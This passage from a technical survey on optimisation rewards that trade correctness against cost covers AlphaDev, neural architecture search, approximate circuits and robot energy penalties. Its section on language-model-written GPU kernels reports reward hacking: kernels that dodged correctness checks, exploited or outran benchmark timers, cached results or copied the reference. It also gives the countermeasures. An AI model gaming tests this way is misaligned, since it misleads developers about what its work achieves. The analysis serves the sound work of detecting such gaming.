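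Fawzi and colleagues also trained a version to minimise running time on a particular chip. Its score includes a penalty proportional to the measured time, but only for finished games, because only a correct method can be timed. The gated rewards for chip design added a bonus for low cost after a pass, whereas here a pass brings an extra penalty, so a large enough weight on time could make failure score better than success. The penalty for unfinished games has to be large enough to prevent this. Fawzi and colleagues state as a general rule that using up the moves on purpose must never be advantageous.

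AlphaTensor found a way to multiply 4×4 matrices in 47 multiplications in arithmetic modulo 2, where every number is 0 or 1. In ordinary arithmetic, it reduced the multiplications for a 4×5 matrix times a 5×5 matrix from 80 to 76. These methods need no separate correctness test, since reducing the tensor to zero proves that they work. But the proof applies to exact arithmetic, and Fawzi and colleagues did not optimise for numerical stability, which determines how rounding errors build up on a real chip.

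### Correctness and latency in AlphaDev

Few programs can be built in a way that guarantees they are correct. *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi et al., 2023) describes AlphaDev, a related system trained to write short sorting programs one machine instruction at a time. After each instruction, AlphaDev runs the program on test inputs and compares the results with the correct order. The reward combines this measure of correctness with the program's running time. For programs without branches, where length is a good guide to running time, the reward uses a penalty for each instruction instead of measured running time.

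Sorting suits this approach because the tests can be complete. Google DeepMind (2023) explains that the tests for three-element sorting cover all combinations of sequences of three elements. A program that only compares and moves its inputs handles 10, 20 and 30 exactly as it handles 1, 2 and 3, so testing every possible ordering is enough. Three numbers have 13 orderings, including ties.

Testing the whole program also allowed changes that an equivalence check on each part would have rejected. One fragment of the standard three-element program calculates the smallest of A, B and C. AlphaDev's version saves one instruction by calculating only the smaller of A and B. This is a different function, but an earlier step guarantees that B is no larger than C, so the complete program still sorts correctly.

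The three-element program has 17 instructions, compared with 18 for the best human version. The five-element program has 42, compared with 46. For lists of varying length, AlphaDev minimised measured latency instead, and its programs ran 4 to 6 per cent faster than the human ones. Engineers have added its routines for three, four and five elements to a standard C++ library.

AlphaDev's largest gain was a program for decoding numbers in a common data format, which ran about three times as fast as the human version on single values. AlphaDev checked it on 80 inputs chosen to cover common uses. There is no evidence that the program is wrong, but unlike the complete tests used for sorting, these 80 examples can't rule out a fault on a rare input.

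Mankowitz and colleagues also adapted STOKE's kind of random search to the same tasks. It minimised

correctness error + α × program length,

where α sets the price of an instruction. One of the error measures they tried was the share of items in the wrong place. Over the six orderings of three different numbers, an empty program leaves 12 of 18 items in the wrong place and scores 2/3, while the 17-instruction program scores 17α. The working program therefore beats the empty one only if α is below about 0.039.

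When the random search started from an empty program, it missed the shortest programs for fixed-length lists and found no solution for lists of varying length. Starting from a nearly optimal sorting program, it matched AlphaDev on the fixed-length tasks in less computing time, but AlphaDev's programs were still faster on lists of varying length. As with STOKE, the combined score was much easier to use when the search started from a working program. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the score, because AlphaDev also used a trained neural network to guide its search.

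### GPU programs written by language models

Since 2025, several groups have used language models to write kernels, small programs that run operations such as matrix multiplication on a graphics processor (GPU). Many of these groups test their kernels on KernelBench, a set of 250 tasks, each with a reference program written in the machine-learning library PyTorch. The evaluation compares the kernel's output with the reference output, then divides the reference program's running time by the kernel's.

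This score can fail in two ways. A gap in the correctness check can let a program pass without doing the required computation, and a timer that stops too early can make a correct program appear far faster than it is. Like the chip-design reward that divided by cost, the ratio has no upper limit, so either error can greatly inflate the score.

The Japanese company Sakana AI had the first kind of failure in February 2025. It announced that its AI CUDA Engineer could write kernels 10 to 100 times as fast as PyTorch's. Lange's report for the company came with the generated kernels, so outsiders could run them. According to Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims that its AI can dramatically speed up model training*, one user measured a program three times slower than the original, and Lucas Beyer of OpenAI blamed a subtle bug in Sakana's code.

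The newsletter Import AI (2025) reported that a user had also found that some kernels avoided the correctness check. Sakana confirmed this in a statement quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*. The company apologised, made its evaluation stricter and promised revised results. The measured slowdown concerns one program, so it can't be used as a corrected average. But because kernels could avoid the check, the reported speeds were no longer evidence that the programs did the required work.

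The second kind of failure affected a system called CUDA-L1. An earlier abstract of *CUDA-L1* gave an average speed-up of 17.7 times over the 250 tasks and a peak of 449 times. The current version (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an average of 3.12, a median of 1.42 and a peak of 120.

Li and colleagues explain that 82 of the 250 programs in their initial implementation exploited a benchmark timer that missed part of the work, which produced an overall 18-fold speed-up. If the other 168 programs averaged about 3-fold, the 82 must have averaged nearly 50-fold. A warning on the project page, DeepReinforce's *CUDA-L1*, calls these speed-ups "entirely fake" because actual performance did not change. The 18-fold figure is close to the 17.7 in the earlier abstract, so both may describe the same result. Li and colleagues also fixed several other faults but do not say how much each contributed.

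Some of those faults also concerned timing. GitHub users found programs that postponed the calculation until after the timer had stopped, so the answers were correct but the measured times were too short. Other faults concerned function, with some programs reducing the size of the problem and some reusing stored results from earlier inputs. The stored results occasionally passed because the check accepts small differences from the reference.

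A tolerance of this kind is hard to avoid. Computers round the results of decimal arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. Faster programs often change the order, so requiring identical output would reject many good ones. CUDA-L1 therefore has no final proof like STOKE's. It checks finished programs by comparing outputs on random inputs, as it does during training.

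### What stricter checks changed

Li and colleagues tested programs on 1,000 random inputs instead of the five used in earlier work. This lowers the 95 per cent confidence limit on a passing program's failure rate from about 45 per cent to about 0.3 per cent. They also made the timer wait for all of a program's work and added a check that a real result exists when timing ends.

GPU timing is noisy even without such faults, so during training they ran each candidate for 30 minutes, alternating with the reference in random order. If a speed-up exceeded 3, or was more than twice the previous best, they repeated the measurement on another GPU of the same type and accepted it only if the two agreed within 10 per cent. This catches a chance error on one machine, but not a timer that misses the same work on every machine, because the two measurements will still agree.

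A second language model inspects programs whose reward jumps sharply, using similar known cases as examples. To limit how much one result can influence training, Li and colleagues also rescale rewards by mean and standard deviation, much as ChipSeek does, and cut off anything beyond 1.5. They justify this limit by saying that a speed-up of 1.5 times is already significant, but after rescaling, the limit is 1.5 standard deviations.

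The order of training resembles STOKE's two phases. The model first learns to write programs that run and give correct answers, with no reward for speed. After this stage, 247 of its 250 programs worked and the average speed-up was 1.36. Training for speed then raised the average speed-up to 3.12 and the number of working programs to 249. The table compares those programs with the plain reference and with three faster ways of running it.

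| Compared with | Average speed-up | Median speed-up | Programs more than 1% faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reference | 3.12 | 1.42 | 226 of 250 |
| PyTorch's compiler | 2.77 | 1.72 | 203 of 250 |
| The compiler with reduced overhead | 2.88 | 1.67 | 200 of 250 |
| CUDA Graphs, which launch many operations at once | 2.81 | 1.20 | 147 of 229 |

The medians represent a typical result better, since a few very large speed-ups raise the averages. About a third of the programs brought no meaningful gain over CUDA Graphs. The improvement that remains after the corrections is still useful but much smaller than the original headline figure.

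A large speed-up doesn't prove that a program is wrong. One task multiplies a matrix by a diagonal matrix, which has zeros everywhere except on its diagonal. The reference carries out the full multiplication, including the zeros. CUDA-L1's program multiplies each row by a single number and runs 64 times as fast. It skips almost all of the reference's work, but the skipped work didn't affect the answer. A logic synthesiser likewise removes only gates that don't affect the output.

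*KernelBench v0.1*, from the benchmark's maintainers at Scaling Intelligence Lab, lists the opposite case among the common failures. A program that did nothing passed because the evaluation read its output from reused memory. The reward required passing the correctness check, but this empty design passed it and had almost no running time.

The lab's list also includes programs that call existing library routines instead of implementing the operation, and programs that contain a new kernel but never run it. These give correct answers, so a test of outputs alone can't exclude them. *Kevin* (2025), which describes another model trained on KernelBench tasks, reports that the model sometimes copied the reference, so its developers added strict rules to reject such answers. Training raised the share of correct kernels from 56 to 82 per cent. An engineer who only wants fast code may be happy with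 a library call, but it doesn't show a researcher whether the model can write kernels.

The lab also recommends checking whether a claimed speed is plausible, which takes only simple arithmetic. Multiplying two 4,096×4,096 matrices by the schoolbook method takes about 137 billion operations. A chip that performs at most 20 trillion operations per second needs at least about 7 milliseconds for this. A measured time of 1 millisecond would mean that the program used a method with far fewer operations, skipped required work or did work that the timer didn't measure. This check can't distinguish between these explanations, but it can be used to pick out programs that someone should read.

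A benchmark can also cap the reward for speed, as GateTruth does for chip designs. *hungry hungry reward hackers and how we catch them* describes such a benchmark, in which models try to speed up existing software. A change succeeds if it preserves correctness and achieves at least 95 per cent of an expert's speed-up, and any further speed-up earns no extra credit. The speed requirement also excludes correct programs that are too slow, the problem named in the title of *Correct but Slow* (Li, Rathnasuriya and Yang, 2026), a study of kernels in newer GPU languages such as Triton and TileLang.

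The hardest failures to catch are those the evaluation's designers haven't thought of. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* studies them by withholding some tasks from the agents. It covers three leading models and thousands of attempts to optimise GPU kernels and other algorithms. While an agent improves its code, it sees only a substitute score that takes little compute, and the researchers then evaluate the code on the real tasks. A program that has merely adapted to the substitute should lose its advantage on the real tasks, even if nobody has identified the gap it used.

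## Cases where function may be traded for cost: network search and approximate circuits

An image classifier that mislabels some photographs can still be useful, whereas an ordinary adder that gets one sum wrong is broken. A phone maker may accept a few more mistakes from a classifier in exchange for a faster response. Some arithmetic circuits can also give slightly wrong results without spoiling the task they serve. The argument for a soft term is strongest for these classifiers and circuits, because they can be less accurate and still be useful.

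### A reward for accurate, fast networks

Neural architecture search automates the choice of a network's layout, such as how many layers it has and how large they are. Tan, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *MnasNet*, used it to design image classifiers for phones. A controller proposes networks, and the system trains each one briefly, measures its accuracy and times it on a Pixel phone. The controller then learns to propose networks with a higher reward, which is

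accuracy × (latency / target)^w.

Latency is the time the network needs to process an image. The exponent w can differ for networks within the target and networks beyond it, and Tan and colleagues compared two settings:

- In the hard setting, w is 0 up to the target and −1 beyond it. Only accuracy counts until the target, and a network that takes twice as long as the target loses half its score.
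- In the soft setting, w is −0.07 everywhere, so every saving in time earns a little.

Even the hard setting is a soft term in the sense used so far, because a slow network loses points but stays admissible.

The value −0.07 comes from an observation by Tan and colleagues that doubling the latency usually raised accuracy by about 5 per cent of its value. For the slower network to score the same as the faster one, 1.05 × 2^w must equal 1, which gives w ≈ −0.07.

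Their search had a target of 75 milliseconds, and they published three networks from it. The table applies both settings to the final accuracies. It also includes a network that always gives the same label and is assumed to take one microsecond.

| Network | Latency (ms) | Accuracy (%) | Soft score | Hard score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MnasNet-A1 | 78 | 75.2 | 0.750 | 0.723 |
| MnasNet-A2 | 84 | 75.6 | 0.750 | 0.675 |
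| MnasNet-A3 | 103 | 76.7 | 0.750 | 0.558 |
| Constant guess | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.001 |

The soft setting gives the three published networks almost the same score. Tan and colleagues intended this because they wanted several good compromises from one search, which took four and a half days on 64 of Google's TPU chips. In the hard setting, the controller mostly sampled fast networks, which avoided the penalty. In the soft setting, it also sampled networks with latencies below 40 and above 110 milliseconds. All three published networks miss the latency target, which is acceptable only if the target is a preference rather than a requirement.

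### Why the constant guess loses

The images come from ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories, so a constant guess is right about one time in 1,000. MnasNet-A1 is about 750 times as accurate. To compensate at an exponent of −0.07, the constant guess's latency would have to fall to 750^(−1/0.07), or about 10^−41, of the target. That is less than 10^−42 seconds, while one clock cycle of a phone's processor takes roughly half a nanosecond.

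The small exponent matters as much as the multiplication, because the reward still divides by a power of the latency and so has no upper limit as latency approaches zero. With an exponent of −1 at all latencies, a constant guess would have the highest reward once it took less than about a tenth of a millisecond.

Tan and colleagues expected a weighted sum to work too. If the score is accuracy − m × latency, the constant guess, which has almost no latency, beats MnasNet-A1 once m × 78 exceeds 0.751. This happens when m is above about one percentage point of accuracy per millisecond. Near MnasNet-A1, the exponent of −0.07 is equivalent to about 0.07 percentage points per millisecond, so a designer would have to set m to about 14 times that value before the constant guess won.

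Reusing m on slower hardware can make the additive score rank the constant guess above an accurate network. At 0.07 points per millisecond, a network with MnasNet-A1's accuracy scores below the constant guess if it takes more than about 1.1 seconds. With the product, a slower device that multiplies every latency by 15 changes every score by a common factor, so the ranking stays the same. Dividing the latency by a target suited to the new device would also protect the additive score.

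The product is less safe on easier tasks. In a task with two equally common classes, a constant guess is right half the time. With the same exponent of −0.07, it scores higher than a network that is 95 per cent accurate and exactly on a target of 75 milliseconds if it runs in less than about 8 microseconds. Returning a fixed label takes far less time than that, so the search would select the empty design. As with the AND and parity circuits, the result depends on how well a constant imitates the required function.

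A ceiling on the cost reward helps here too. *N2N Learning* (2017) describes a method for compressing an existing network, using a reward that multiplies relative accuracy by C(2 − C), where C is the share of the network removed. The second factor never exceeds 1, so in the two-class example a constant guess scores at most 0.53, while a network that keeps its full accuracy at half the size scores 0.75.

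### Missing the latency target

Some products have a strict time limit, such as a vision system in a self-driving car. Bender, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Can weight sharing outperform random architecture search?*, found the soft reward awkward for meeting such a limit. In their search system, TuNAS, they typically had to try seven exponents, from −0.03 to −0.09, to get a network near the required latency, which multiplied the computation needed for the search by seven.

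Five identical searches with the exponent set to −0.07 returned networks with latencies between 74 and 82 milliseconds and validation accuracies between 75.8 and 76.4 per cent, so the exponent alone did not determine the latency. The ties that gave Tan and colleagues a choice of networks are a drawback here, because when many networks have nearly the same reward, a small change in training can decide which one the search returns.

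The hard setting could also give networks faster than necessary. With a strong penalty and a target of about 85 milliseconds, the controller settled on networks that took about 75 milliseconds. The controller learns a probability distribution over networks and maximises the average reward, so it favours networks well below the target to avoid sampling one that exceeds it.

Bender and colleagues replaced both settings with

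accuracy − b × |latency / target − 1|,

where b is a positive weight. A network now loses points for being too fast as well as too slow. The constant guess loses almost the whole of b in addition to having poor accuracy, so no value of b can make it beat a more accurate network that is on target. The cost of this protection is an assumption that larger networks are usually more accurate. If the search found an equally accurate network at half the latency, the reward would count the saving against it.

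With a target of 84 milliseconds, the new reward produced networks with a latency of 84.1 ± 0.4 milliseconds, compared with 79.5 ± 3.3 for the soft reward. Test accuracy was about the same, at 75.0 and 74.8 per cent. The benefits were therefore better control over latency and fewer searches.

This reward also has a threshold for the weight b. The controller's networks averaged 134 milliseconds at b = 0.01 and 104 at b = 0.02, then stayed between 83 and 84 from b = 0.05 to b = 1. This fits the earlier account of penalties with a kink, which are exact once the weight exceeds the slope they have to counteract. By the MnasNet rule of thumb, accuracy near the target rises by about 0.05 for each unit of latency / target, so the threshold should be about 0.05.

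The final network can miss the target even when the average over sampled networks meets it. At b = 0.05 the average was 84.2 milliseconds, but the network built from the most likely choices took only 75.8. Bender and colleagues corrected this by increasing the controller's learning rate during the search, so that by the end it sampled little besides the most likely network.

### Enforcing the latency limit

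*HardCoRe-NAS* (Nayman, Aflalo and colleagues, 2021) maximises accuracy while keeping the estimated latency within a limit throughout the search. This reverses the chip examples, since the limit applies to cost and function is the quantity to improve. An empty network meets the limit but has the worst accuracy, so this form needs no separate check of function.

They illustrate the weakness of soft penalties with a toy problem: minimise the sum of the squares of ten numbers that must add up to 1. The empty design is ten zeros, which has zero cost and meets none of the requirement. If the penalty is λ times the squared shortfall, the numbers in the best solution add up to 10λ / (1 + 10λ). This is 0.5 at λ = 0.1 and 0.99 at λ = 10, and it stays below 1 for any finite λ. The example is poor evidence on speed, however, because each step of the constrained method, as printed, already solves the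 entire toy problem.

During the search, a network is a blend of options, and a final rounding step chooses one option for each part. The usual method takes the option with the largest share, which can break a time limit that the blend met. With limits of 45 and 60 milliseconds, it produced networks that took 50 and 66 milliseconds. Nayman and colleagues include the limit in the rounding step, and their networks took 45 and 60 milliseconds.

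Even so, the guarantee covers only the estimated latency. When timed, four of the eight final networks exceeded their limits by one or two milliseconds, including one designed for 25 milliseconds on a graphics processor that took 27. An engineer with a strict latency limit would have to leave a margin or time the finished network.

The constrained networks were also more accurate than others of similar speed. On an Intel processor, the network designed for 45 milliseconds took 44 milliseconds and reached 76.4 per cent accuracy, while MobileNetV3, a standard mobile network, took 45 milliseconds and reached 75.2 per cent. This comparison does not isolate the effect of the constraint, because the method also uses a different search space and trains the candidates differently.

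A network search can produce overly simple networks even when it does not reward speed. According to Nayman and colleagues, this often happened in earlier searches that trained the candidates and chose between them at the same time. Many layers in the resulting networks were skip connections, which pass data on unchanged. Small networks learn faster, so they perform better early in training, and the search then selects and trains them more often. Nayman and colleagues avoid this by training all the options evenly before the search, and they also require at least two blocks of layers in each of the network's five stages.

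### How current searches handle latency

Single weighted rewards remain common. *Coverage You Can Steer* (Brandimarte, Aranjuelo and colleagues, 2026) describes hardware-aware search in general as maximising one reward that combines accuracy with hardware penalties. In the paper's experiments, the controller learned to raise its average reward but did no better than random search at finding the best network. The same gap between the average reward and the network finally chosen had caused problems in TuNAS.

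Another approach keeps the weighted sum and adjusts the weight during the search. In *Exploring Deep-to-Shallow Transformable Neural Networks for Intelligent Embedded Systems* (2025), the weight on latency rises or falls until the predicted latency equals the target, much as a Lagrange multiplier would. *On Hardware-Aware Design and Optimization of Edge Intelligence* (2026) reports that a method of this kind, LightNAS, needs only one search where earlier methods needed several. The same method also worked for an energy target.

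Work on language models often starts from an explicit budget. *Nemotron-Flash* (2025) searches for the model that best predicts text among those that generate it within a target time. In *Heterogeneous Structured Pruning Under Resource Constraints for Hardware-Efficient Large Language Models* (2026), a solver divides a fixed budget of time or memory among the parts of a model. *ACSeL* (2026) describes a search for the configuration with the highest predicted quality among those that fit the device. The search replaces compute-heavy benchmark runs with a quick estimate of quality, so the result also depends on how good that estimate is.

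Designers who have not settled on a budget can search for the whole trade-off curve. *MOSHO* (2026) presents a search for a set of networks that balance accuracy and latency differently. According to *MobileLLM-Flash* (2026), Meta built a model that predicts latency, then ran a search like this for language models on phones. Tan and colleagues chose the soft reward for the same purpose, but it requires fixing an exponent in advance.

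### Circuits with permitted errors

Approximate circuits save area or power by giving slightly wrong results. They suit tasks such as image processing and running neural networks, where small errors in many multiplications may barely affect the final output. Designers could add a weighted error term to the cost, but they usually set a limit on the error instead.

Češka, Matyáš and colleagues (2022), in *Designing Approximate Arithmetic Circuits with Combined Error Constraints*, score a circuit by its power consumption if its error is within the limit, and give it a score of infinity otherwise. *ArithsGen* (2022) describes the simplest form of the search, which starts from an exact circuit, makes random changes, and keeps a change only if the area does not grow and the error stays below the threshold. The search therefore always has a circuit that meets the error threshold to return.

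One reason for using a limit is that the designer usually knows it, because the application normally determines how large the worst error may be (*Adaptive Verifiability-Driven Strategy for Evolutionary Approximation of Arithmetic Circuits*, 2020). Another is that repeated searches are practical. Češka and colleagues allowed one hour per run, so they could trace the trade-off curve by running a new search at each limit. For eight-bit multipliers, this gave considerably better circuits than a single search for the whole curve. Tan and colleagues' searches took days on 64 chips, so they had more reason to want several answers from one search.

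### Which error limits exclude a constant

An error limit excludes a circuit with a constant output only if that circuit has a large error on the chosen measure. An eight-bit multiplier for unsigned numbers has 65,536 input pairs and 16 output bits. For each measure, the table shows the constant with the lowest error. Errors in the first, second and fourth rows are percentages of the output range of 65,536. The last column uses the threshold formula to give the soft-term weight at which an exact multiplier, with its power set to 100, would beat that constant.

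| Error measure | Best constant | Its error | Weight needed per percentage point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest error on any input | 32,512 | 49.6% | 2.0 |
| Average size of the error | about 12,000 | about 17% | about 6 |
| Share of wrong outputs | 0 | 99.2% | 1.0 |
| Average error, with positive and negative errors cancelling | 16,256 | 0.0004% | about 260,000 |
| Whether multiplication by zero is correct | 0 | none | no weight is enough |

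Any reasonable limit on the first three measures rules out every circuit with a constant output, but the other two measures each allow one. The average product is 16,256.25, so the errors of a circuit that always returns 16,256 nearly cancel out. A circuit that always returns 0 is correct whenever an input is 0.

Češka and colleagues saw this happen in their experiments under each of two hard constraints, both of which the search met. When they required only correct multiplication by zero, the search returned trivial circuits, such as one that always outputs 0. The search also removed a large part of the logic when they limited only the average error, with positive and negative errors allowed to cancel, even at very small limits.

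Neural networks multiply by zero very often, so it is useful to require a circuit to get those products right as well as limiting its largest or average error. Adding this requirement changed the median power by less than about 1 per cent on average. The test inputs also need to be chosen carefully, because if most multiplications in a workload involve a zero, a circuit that always returns 0 gives mostly correct answers on that workload.

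A limit on the share of wrong outputs does not restrict how large the errors are. Češka and colleagues found that circuits designed under this limit alone performed far from the best on error size, while circuits designed for small errors were often wrong. Combining the two kinds of limit gave nearly the best results on every measure they tracked. However, no circuit saved more than 30 per cent of the power unless at least 70 per cent of outputs were allowed to be wrong.

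The limit also depends on how the designer measures the error. Češka and colleagues simulated all 65,536 input pairs, which is impractical for much larger circuits. *Multi-Objective Coevolution of Prompts and Templates for Circuit Approximation* (2026) notes that for such circuits designers use formal methods or estimate the error, and an estimate may miss the worst case.

### What the permitted error saves

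Qi, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *CircuitsDNA*, designed eight-bit multipliers with four accuracy modes that the user can switch between while the circuit runs. Each mode has its own limit on the largest error, as a percentage of the largest possible product. The score is the circuit's area, plus a large fixed penalty if any mode breaks its limit. This is the pass-or-fail flag from the circuit examples, so the penalty only has to exceed the area of some circuit that meets all the limits, such as the one the search starts from. A solver checks the limits, and if it runs out of time, the system tests the candidate on every input.

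With limits of 1, 2.5, 5.5 and 12 per cent, the best multiplier had an area of 151.7 square micrometres, 27 per cent less than the 207.4 of an exact one. When it ran an image classifier in its least accurate mode, its area times power was 56 per cent lower. Two other designs, which had to be exact in their most accurate mode, were slightly larger than the plain exact multiplier because they also needed logic for switching modes.

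Qi and colleagues tested how the errors affect image classifiers by running several with another of their multipliers, which used 10 to 21 per cent less energy per multiplication than the exact one. They briefly retrained each classifier first. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy four of them lost compared with ordinary 32-bit arithmetic.

| Limit on the largest error | LeNet-5 on MNIST | ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50 on ImageNet |
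|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| 1% | 0.0 | 0.2 | 1.1 | not reported |
| 2.5% | 0.0 | 0.5 | 3.8 | not reported |
| 5.5% | 0.1 | 1.5 | not reported | not reported |

Part of each loss comes from using eight-bit numbers, since even exact eight-bit arithmetic differs from the 32-bit figure by up to about a point. The rest varies widely between networks. With an error limit of 2.5 per cent, the first network shows no visible difference, while the third loses nearly four points. A single weight that converts arithmetic error into area would therefore suit some networks and harm others. Qi and colleagues recommend choosing the mode for each network or layer.

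### How far the trade may go

A soft term suits a quantity that the designer is willing to trade over the whole range the optimiser can reach. In MnasNet that range was narrow because the search took its layout from MobileNetV2, an existing neural network for phones. The search could choose the type of operation and a few other settings for each block, but it could add or remove at most one layer per block and make layers at most a quarter wider or narrower. It could not produce a network that always gives the same answer, so the reward only had to rank networks that resembled a working classifier. A circuit search that deletes gates one at a time can continue until the circuit's output is constant, so it needs a hard limit on error to mark the point where the errors become unacceptable.

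Designers can combine the two forms by using a hard constraint to exclude levels of function they would never accept and a weight to trade off the rest against cost. *elasticAI.explorer* (2026) describes a search tool that first removes networks that break a hard constraint, then ranks the others by a weighted sum with weights chosen by the user. In *HERCULES* (2026), accuracy is both a quantity to improve and a hard constraint.

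In the two-class example, a minimum accuracy of 90 per cent would exclude the network that always guesses the same class, and the remaining networks could then be ranked using the exponent of −0.07. The minimum works only if the test images contain both classes in reasonable numbers. If 95 per cent of them belonged to one class, a network that always named that class would pass.

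## Energy and impact penalties that make doing nothing best

A robot that stands still uses very little power, so a reward that penalises energy use can make standing still its best behaviour. Engineers often train such robots by reinforcement learning, in which a program called the agent observes its situation, chooses an action and receives a reward at each step. Training adjusts the agent's policy, the rule it uses to choose actions, to increase the expected total reward. Later rewards usually count for less, reduced by a discount factor γ just below 1 for each step.

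A policy that never moves is the equivalent of the empty circuit or program in the earlier examples. But a policy acts repeatedly, so it can also meet a requirement on average by working only part of the time.

### A robot that will not walk slowly

Suppose a robot uses no power when it stands and 4 + v² when it walks at speed v, in arbitrary units. The 4 is the fixed power needed to move the legs at all. The reward is w·v minus the power, where w is the weight on speed. If the robot walks, its best speed is w/2, which gives a reward of w²/4 − 4. Standing gives a reward of 0.

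| Weight w | Best walking speed | Reward at that speed | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | −3 | stands |
| 3 | 1.5 | −1.75 | stands |
| 4 | 2 | 0 | either |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2.25 | walks at 2.5 |
| 6 | 3 | 5 | walks at 3 |

As the weight passes 4, the speed jumps from 0 to 2. No weight makes the robot hold a speed of 1, because speeds between 0 and 2 are on a non-convex part of the trade-off curve.

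A hard constraint that the speed be at least 1 at every moment gives a steady speed of 1, at a cost of 5. A soft term can do the same if its weight w applies to the shortfall max(0, 1 − v) instead of to the speed. Standing then scores −w and walking at speed 1 scores −5, so walking scores higher for any w above 5.

The optimum changes if the constraint applies only to the average speed. A robot that walks at a speed of 2 half the time and stands still for the rest averages 1, and its average cost is 4, compared with 5 for walking steadily at 1. The cost per unit of distance is lowest at a speed of 2, so no other schedule has a lower average cost. This schedule may suit a delivery robot, but not one that has to walk beside a person.

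An average over many runs allows a worse result, because a robot can meet it while standing still for entire runs. For each run, the robot could choose with equal probability to walk at 2 or stand still the whole time. Its expected speed would still be 1 and its expected cost still 4, although about half of its runs would be the empty design.

### Why the average form has no duality gap

The possibility of mixing behaviours explains a theorem by Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*. For any multiplier λ, the lowest possible value of

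cost − λ × (average speed − 1)

is a lower bound on what the constrained robot must pay. In the walking example, the bound is λ up to λ = 4 and falls after that, so the best bound is 4. The duality gap is the difference between the true constrained cost and the best bound. A robot that has to average a speed of 1 pays 4, so the gap is zero. A robot that has to keep one constant speed pays 5, which leaves a gap of 1.

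Paternain and colleagues prove that the gap is always zero when the objective and the requirements are expected totals over time. They describe each policy by the discounted share of time it spends on each combination of state and action. For any two policies, there is a third whose shares are the average of theirs, so its reward and its performance on every requirement are averages too. A straight line of achievable policies therefore joins any two points on the trade-off graph, so the graph has no inward bulges. The theorem assumes that rewards are bounded and that some policy exceeds every requirement.

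In practice the policy is a neural network, which can only approximate the ideal policy. Paternain and colleagues show that if the network's action probabilities are within ε of the ideal policy's, the two policies' shares of time differ by at most ε/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, an error of 0.001 in the probabilities gives a limit of 0.1 on that difference. They conclude that a good enough network can make the loss arbitrarily small.

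The theorem partly answers the objection that some problems have no suitable weight, because here a weight always exists at which the constrained answer is among the best policies. But other policies may be equally good at that weight. At w = 4 the robot earns 0 by standing, by walking at 2 and by every mixture of the two, so maximising the reward does not single out the mixture that averages 1.

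Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give an example where this happens with two requirements. An agent moves between a base and two regions. It must spend at least a third of its time in each region and as much of the rest as possible at the base. From the base it must go to one of the regions, and from a region it can either stay or return. Choosing at random between its two possible moves at every step solves the problem.

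Suppose the agent earns 1 for each step at the base and a fixed weight for each step in a region. If both weights are below 1, it returns to the base as often as it can, which is half the time, and has no incentive to divide the remaining time equally between the regions. If one weight is above 1 and larger than the other, it stays in that region permanently. If both weights equal 1, every policy earns the same.

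Adjusting the weights by the Lagrangian method doesn't fully solve this, because the policy keeps switching between extremes and never settles on the right mixture. When training stops, the latest policy may be one that never leaves a region. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues therefore train one policy that takes the current multipliers as an input, and they keep adjusting the multipliers after training, while the agent is operating. Each multiplier then records how far the agent has fallen behind on a requirement.

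The walking robot would behave similarly. While it stands, it falls behind the required speed and the multiplier rises. Once the multiplier passes 4, the robot walks at slightly over 2 until it has caught up, then stops again. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that such a schedule meets every requirement in the long run at close to the best possible reward. In a simulation with four regions to monitor, all 100 runs met the requirements. The method still doesn't produce a steady speed of 1, because that would require constraining the speed at each moment.

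The theorem also assumes a known or fixed environment. According to *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025), a gap can reappear when the policy must meet its requirements in the worst of a range of possible environments. In the paper's example, an uncertain probability lies between two bounds, and the gap disappears when the bounds are equal.

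### Energy penalties and gaits

Real robots have been trained successfully with energy in a weighted reward. Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Minimizing Energy Consumption Leads to the Emergence of Gaits in Legged Robots*, trained a four-legged robot to move at a target speed. Speed and energy were both part of the objective, and there was no constraint. Leaving out small penalties for drifting sideways and turning, the reward at each step was

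20 × target speed − 20 × |speed − target speed| − 0.04 × power.

The first term is a bonus for staying upright. The second penalises deviation from the target speed instead of rewarding speed itself, so this reward can sustain a slow speed, as the shortfall penalty does in the walking example.

A robot that stands still without using power scores 0, since the first two terms cancel. A robot that walks at the target speed scores more than 0 if it uses less than 500 joules per metre. If the published figures are in joules, the trained robot used 31 joules per metre at the lowest target speed, 41 at the middle one and 91 at the highest. With these gaits, the weight on energy could have been about five times as large before standing still scored better than walking at the highest speed.

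Even with this margin, the robot first learned to stand still, and it began to move only after about 500 of the 15,000 rounds of training. The graded speed penalty drove training away from standing still, which was the empty design in this case.

The robot walked at 0.375 metres per second, trotted at 0.9 and bounced at 1.5, although nobody had programmed these gaits. On the real robot, the average speeds were 0.40, 0.91 and 1.71, so the soft term kept the robot close to the two lower target speeds but less close to the highest. Without the energy penalty, the simulated robot tapped its feet rapidly, which could burn out real motors, so removing the penalty is a poor way to keep the robot from doing nothing.

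In *LoComposition*, Kordos, Franz and colleagues (2026) trained a robot controller to follow speed commands over rough ground while using little energy. They included a weighted energy penalty in the objective and used hardware limits, such as the largest safe torque and joint speed, as constraints. They trained several versions of the controller, each with one component removed or changed. Cost of transport is the energy used divided by the robot's weight and the distance covered.

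| Version | Speed error (m/s) | Terrain level reached | Cost of transport | Steps that broke a limit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.19 | 3.11 | 0.28 | 0.5 |
| No energy penalty | 0.17 | 3.72 | 1.18 | 0.9 |
| No map of the terrain | 0.54 | 1.4 | not measurable | 1.4 |
| Limits as weighted penalties | 0.20 | 3.01 | 0.34 | 1.9 |
| No hardware limits | 0.35 | 2.5 | 1.53 | 53.4 |

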